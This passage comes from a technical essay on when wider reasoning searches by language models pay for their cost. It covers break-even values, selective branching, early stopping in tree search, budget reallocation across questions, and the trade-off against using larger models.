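For a question worth 50 cents, a single pass is the best choice, because four trees would reduce losses from errors by 1.6 cents but cost 3.9 cents more. Four trees become worth the extra cost when a question is worth about $1.22, and eight when it is worth $10, so four is the best choice for a $5 question.

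Two trees are never the best choice, so testing one step at a time can mislead. For a question worth $3, going from one pass to two trees doesn't pay, and someone who tested only that step would stay with one pass. Going straight to four trees prevents 9.6 cents' worth of errors for 3.9 cents. Real error curves are noisy enough that it is worth comparing several widths before choosing one.

For the $100 question, the price hardly matters. Sixteen trees would cost another eight cents, so they would pay for themselves if they cut the error rate by even 0.08 percentage points, less than one problem in a thousand. A test set of 500 problems can't detect that small a change, and the case for going from four trees to eight already rests on a difference of two problems. A sensible stopping point is the widest search with some evidence of a benefit. Going wider is a gamble that the error rate is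 still falling.

Delay also has a cost. In the AIME example, voting one chain at a time saves 711,000 tokens but takes about 54 minutes longer. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that saves 71 cents, so it is worthwhile only if each minute of delay costs less than 1.3 cents. That is easily true for an overnight job, but not when someone is waiting at a screen.

### Branching only where there is a choice

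Reducing the compute a search uses without raising its error rate makes the search worthwhile for lower-value problems. Chain-in-Tree saves compute by branching only at steps where there seems to be more than one reasonable way to continue. Before expanding a partial solution, the program has the model generate one next step, and a judge rates how logically necessary that step is on a scale from 1 to 4. If the rating is high, the program adds the step without sampling alternatives. If the rating is low, it keeps the step as one candidate, samples others, and searches as usual.

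Li added this check to the Tree of Thoughts beam search and to ReST-MCTS*, a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a PRM. The next table converts the running times for Qwen3-32B on the 100 MATH-500 problems into dollars, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows how much a right answer must be worth before each method beats a single chain.

| Method | Error rate | Hours per 100 problems | Extra cost per problem | Break-even value |
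|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 21% | 1.61 | – | – |
| Beam search | 13% | 20.96 | $0.39 | $4.84 |
| Beam search, selective branching | 14% | 4.57 | $0.06 | $0.85 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 13% | 11.99 | $0.21 | $2.60 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, selective branching | 12% | 2.11 | $0.01 | $0.11 |

Selective branching lowers the break-even value by a factor of about six for beam search and more than twenty for Monte Carlo tree search. The search in the final row took less time than two independent chains would. But its nine-point lead over a single chain is less than twice the standard error of that lead if the two runs are independent. The chains averaged only 781 tokens, so Qwen3's long reasoning mode was probably off, and turning it on would have been another way to use the extra compute. Li did not test majority voting, although the 21 hours of the full beam search were enough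 to run about 13 chains per problem.

Li summarises the saving in running time as 75–85%, but individual results range from 40% to 82% across the 14 combinations of model, search method and test set. Accuracy also depends on the judge. When Llama3-8B ran the beam search on MATH-500 and judged its own steps, the check saved 69% of the time, but accuracy fell from 39% to 27%, below the 34% of a single chain. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy was 36%, but the saving fell to 40%. A weak judge tends to label too many steps unavoidable, which reduces the search to a single chain.

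Another version of the check samples several next steps and branches only if they disagree. This was sometimes slower than the full search, with total running time rising by 63% in the worst case. In another case, generation time fell by 34%, but total time still rose by 12% because comparing the candidates took more time than the reduced generation saved. Li proves that selective branching never increases the number of generation calls, but the proof assumes a fixed search depth. In practice, a few problems led to unusually deep or wide trees, and the number of calls rose by as much as 38%.

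On the block-stacking tasks, this version cut the cost of the search from $8.86 to $1.67, but it solved two of the ten tasks instead of five. A single chain of actions also solved two, for $0.55.

### Stopping a search early

A search can also save compute by stopping as soon as more work looks pointless. Stopping when a finished solution scores above a set threshold helps with easy problems but not with the hardest ones, where no solution scores high enough and the search uses its whole compute budget.

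For those problems, Kim and colleagues added a rule that stops the search when every open branch scores below a threshold. They score a solution by multiplying the PRM's ratings for its steps. Each rating is at most 1, so adding steps can never raise the score. A partial solution with ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.24, so no continuation can reach a threshold of 0.3. The stopping rule ended only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so they relaxed it by ignoring branches whose first step had a low rating.

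The program gives the freed capacity to other searches, prioritising those that have waited longest or are close to the threshold. It runs several of their rollouts in parallel and counts unfinished ones as visits in the PUCT formula, so that the rollouts don't all follow the same branch.

Kim and colleagues report p99 latency up to 2.83 times lower than with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The average improvement was a factor of about 1.6, with stopping on success contributing a factor of 1.38 and the other two changes a further 1.15. But on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-14B usually needed only a few rollouts, and running more of them in parallel cut the number of requests the system could handle by a fifth.

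The accuracy figures are a little less reassuring than the claim that the method preserves accuracy:

| Test and model | Full Monte Carlo tree search | With early stopping and parallel rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-14B | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| AMC23, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| AMC23, Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 65.0% |

All four results are lower, though the largest drop is only three problems and chance could explain any one of them. Most users would accept the small losses on MATH-500 for the shorter wait. The stopping rule's guarantee also applies only to the PRM's score. If the PRM gives too low a score to an unusual but correct line of reasoning, the rule can end a search that was about to succeed.

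### Moving the budget between questions

Early stopping is more useful when the saved compute can go to harder questions. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) applies this idea to a batch of questions with a fixed total budget. In each round, the model writes one new answer to every open question. A question closes when one of its answers scores above a threshold, and the rest of the budget goes to the questions still open.

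If question *i* has a success rate of $p_i$ and the scorer is exact, sampling answers to each question until one is correct takes $\sum_i 1/p_i$ answers on average. Suppose 90 questions have a success rate of 50% and ten have a rate of 5%. Solving them all then takes an average of 180 + 200 = 380 answers. Sampling 20 answers for every question, the average a hard one needs, would take 2,000 and still leave about a third of the hard questions unsolved.

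The measured savings are smaller but substantial. On MATH-500, with a PRM as the scorer and an average of 16 answers per question, the method matched equal allocation with about half the compute for two Llama models. At the same budget, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the final answer was chosen by a vote among Qwen3-4B's answers, and sampling for a question stopped once enough of them agreed. At one budget, the method needed a quarter of the compute that equal allocation did. The gain there was 3.3 points, or one problem.

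Unsolvable questions are the main hazard, because they stay open indefinitely and can use up all the compute saved on easy ones. Zuo and Zhu tested this on MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-1B had failed 16 times. The basic method did poorly. Favouring questions with more varied answers worked better, because the model's attempts at hopeless problems were often incomplete or badly formatted in the same way. Capping the number of answers per question also helps, and the break-even rule provides a cap if the questions are equally valuable. Under that rule, the program should generate the next answer for the question where it is most likely to turn a wrong result into a right one, and stop when that likelihood is too low to justify the compute for any question.

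Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, design the allocation rules. They first recorded 128 chains for each problem, with the model's interim answer after every 500 tokens. Claude Code then wrote programs that decided when to start, continue, drop or stop chains, and tested them on the recordings, so the trials needed no new text from the models. After five rounds on AIME 2024, they took the best program and, without changing it further, tested it on AIME 2025 and a 2025 HMMT set.

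Averaged over four Qwen3 models, the program's low-budget setting scored 45.3% with 331,000 tokens per problem, and a vote over 64 chains scored 45.2%. The low-budget setting used about 69.5% fewer tokens than that vote, but only about 35% fewer than voting one chain at a time, which was nearly as accurate. Compared with the 64-chain vote, it scored 4.3 points higher with the 1.7-billion-parameter model but lower with the other three. With the 4-billion-parameter model, one-at-a-time voting was slightly more accurate than the low-budget setting and used slightly fewer tokens.

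The agent's work took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. That cost appears to leave out the recordings, which used roughly 230 million tokens for the 30 AIME 2024 problems, judging by the token counts for 64-chain votes. The program uses about 750,000 fewer tokens per problem than the 64-chain vote, so after about 300 problems it would have saved as many tokens as the recordings used. Compared with one-at-a-time voting, saving that many would take about 1,300 problems.

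### A larger model instead

The money for a wider search could instead pay for a better model. Two studies from 2024 supported using small models. In one, Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llemma needed about half the operations of the 34-billion-parameter version for similar accuracy, and that with REBASE it beat the larger model's plain majority vote at every budget. However, a 34-billion-parameter model scored everything the small model generated, so generating and scoring each token took about 20% more arithmetic than generating it with the large model alone. The result is better evidence for using a good scorer than for using a small model.

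Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the best model size at a given budget, using Pythia models on GSM8K:

$$\log_{10} C = 1.19\,\log_{10} N + 2.03,$$

where *C* is the number of operations per question and *N* the number of parameters. According to this formula, a tenfold increase in budget calls for a model about seven times as large but only about 1.5 times as many tokens. Small models win at small budgets, but most of each increase should go into a larger model.

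Snell and colleagues included the cost of training. They compared PaLM 2-S* using search or revision with a model about 14 times as large that gave a single answer. A model *M* times as large takes *M* times as much compute to train and to run. If *R* is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on, the small model can use

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

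times its usual inference compute for the same total. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. For *M* = 14, the multiple is 258 at *R* = 0.16, 63 at *R* = 0.79 and 16 at *R* = 22.

At low values of *R*, the small model with extra inference compute was better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on harder ones. At high values, it was better only on easy questions. The high-*R* case is the relevant one for people choosing between existing models, because the training is already done and the small model can make about 14 attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. As in their other tests, Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to measure difficulty, which favoured the small model.

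Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) that a 1B model can outperform a 405B model on MATH-500. Li's results suggest the opposite when the larger model is also newer. On the 100 MATH-500 problems, Llama3-8B with a full beam search had a 61% error rate after 14.7 hours, while one chain from Qwen3-32B had a 21% error rate after 1.6 hours. The two models ran on different GPUs, but that can't explain such a large gap in runtime.

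Zheng and colleagues' tests allow a comparison within one family of recent models. The operation counts below are estimates, assuming two operations per parameter per token, and the accuracies are averages over AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Qwen3 model | Method | Accuracy | Operations per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Vote over 64 chains | 34.3% | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.7B | Agent-designed program, larger budget | 40.6% | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
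| 4B | Voting one chain at a time | 60.2% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8B | Voting one chain at a time | 62.8% | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ |

Moving from the 1.7B model's best result to the 4B model adds 20 points for about a fifth more compute, which is far more per unit of compute than any increase in breadth added in the same tests. Moving from the 4B model to the 8B model adds 2.6 points for nearly three times the compute. These methods vote among whole chains, so the table doesn't show how tree search would perform. Still, the results suggest trying the next larger model before widening a search with a small one, and including the larger model's compute as a row in the break-even table.

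### When checking an answer is free

With a free and exact check, the program can stop at the first correct answer and doesn't have to choose among candidates. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *V* is the value of a correct answer, and *c* is the cost of the attempt.

The probability must account for earlier failures, since a problem that has resisted twenty attempts is probably hard. If success rates across problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). For a question worth 50 cents and attempts costing one cent each, it pays to make up to 48 attempts. Most problems need far fewer, so the average is about 4.5 attempts, or 4.5 cents, and only about 2% of problems remain unsolved. In the earlier example, where the program had no exact check, running even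 two trees was not worthwhile for the same 50-cent question.

The search should stop sooner when more of the problems are very hard. If the density of success rates is proportional to $p^{\beta-1}$, as in the theory of repeated sampling, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures is β/(*n* + 1 + β). At β = 0.3, the 50-cent question should get 14 attempts instead of 48.

Zuo and Zhu found larger gains when they could check answers exactly. On 479 LiveCodeBench questions about code, moving the budget to unsolved questions raised accuracy by 6.5 to 10 points across three models, at average budgets of 8 or 16 answers per question. Dividing the budget equally took two to four times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The questions ask what a program will output, so anyone who could run the program would not need the model. The results are still informative about tasks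 such as writing a formal proof, where finding an answer is hard but a computer can check it.

Ordinary unit tests are less reliable, because a faulty program can pass them. The calculation should include the loss from accepting such a program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that this loss can outweigh the benefit of making more than a few attempts. Any time or money the check takes also adds to *c*.

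An exact check also makes repeated independent attempts a stronger alternative to tree search. They need no step scorer, and solving a problem this way costs *c*/*p* on average, where *c* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is its chance of success. If a chain costs one cent and succeeds 10% of the time, each solved problem costs ten cents on average. A tree that costs eight cents and succeeds 40% of the time costs 20 cents per solved problem. With an exact check, a tree is therefore worth its cost only if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the cost. In the GSM8K tests by Yu, Li and Wang, for instance, eight independent samples with such a check would have beaten a beam search of width 1 that generated about as much text.
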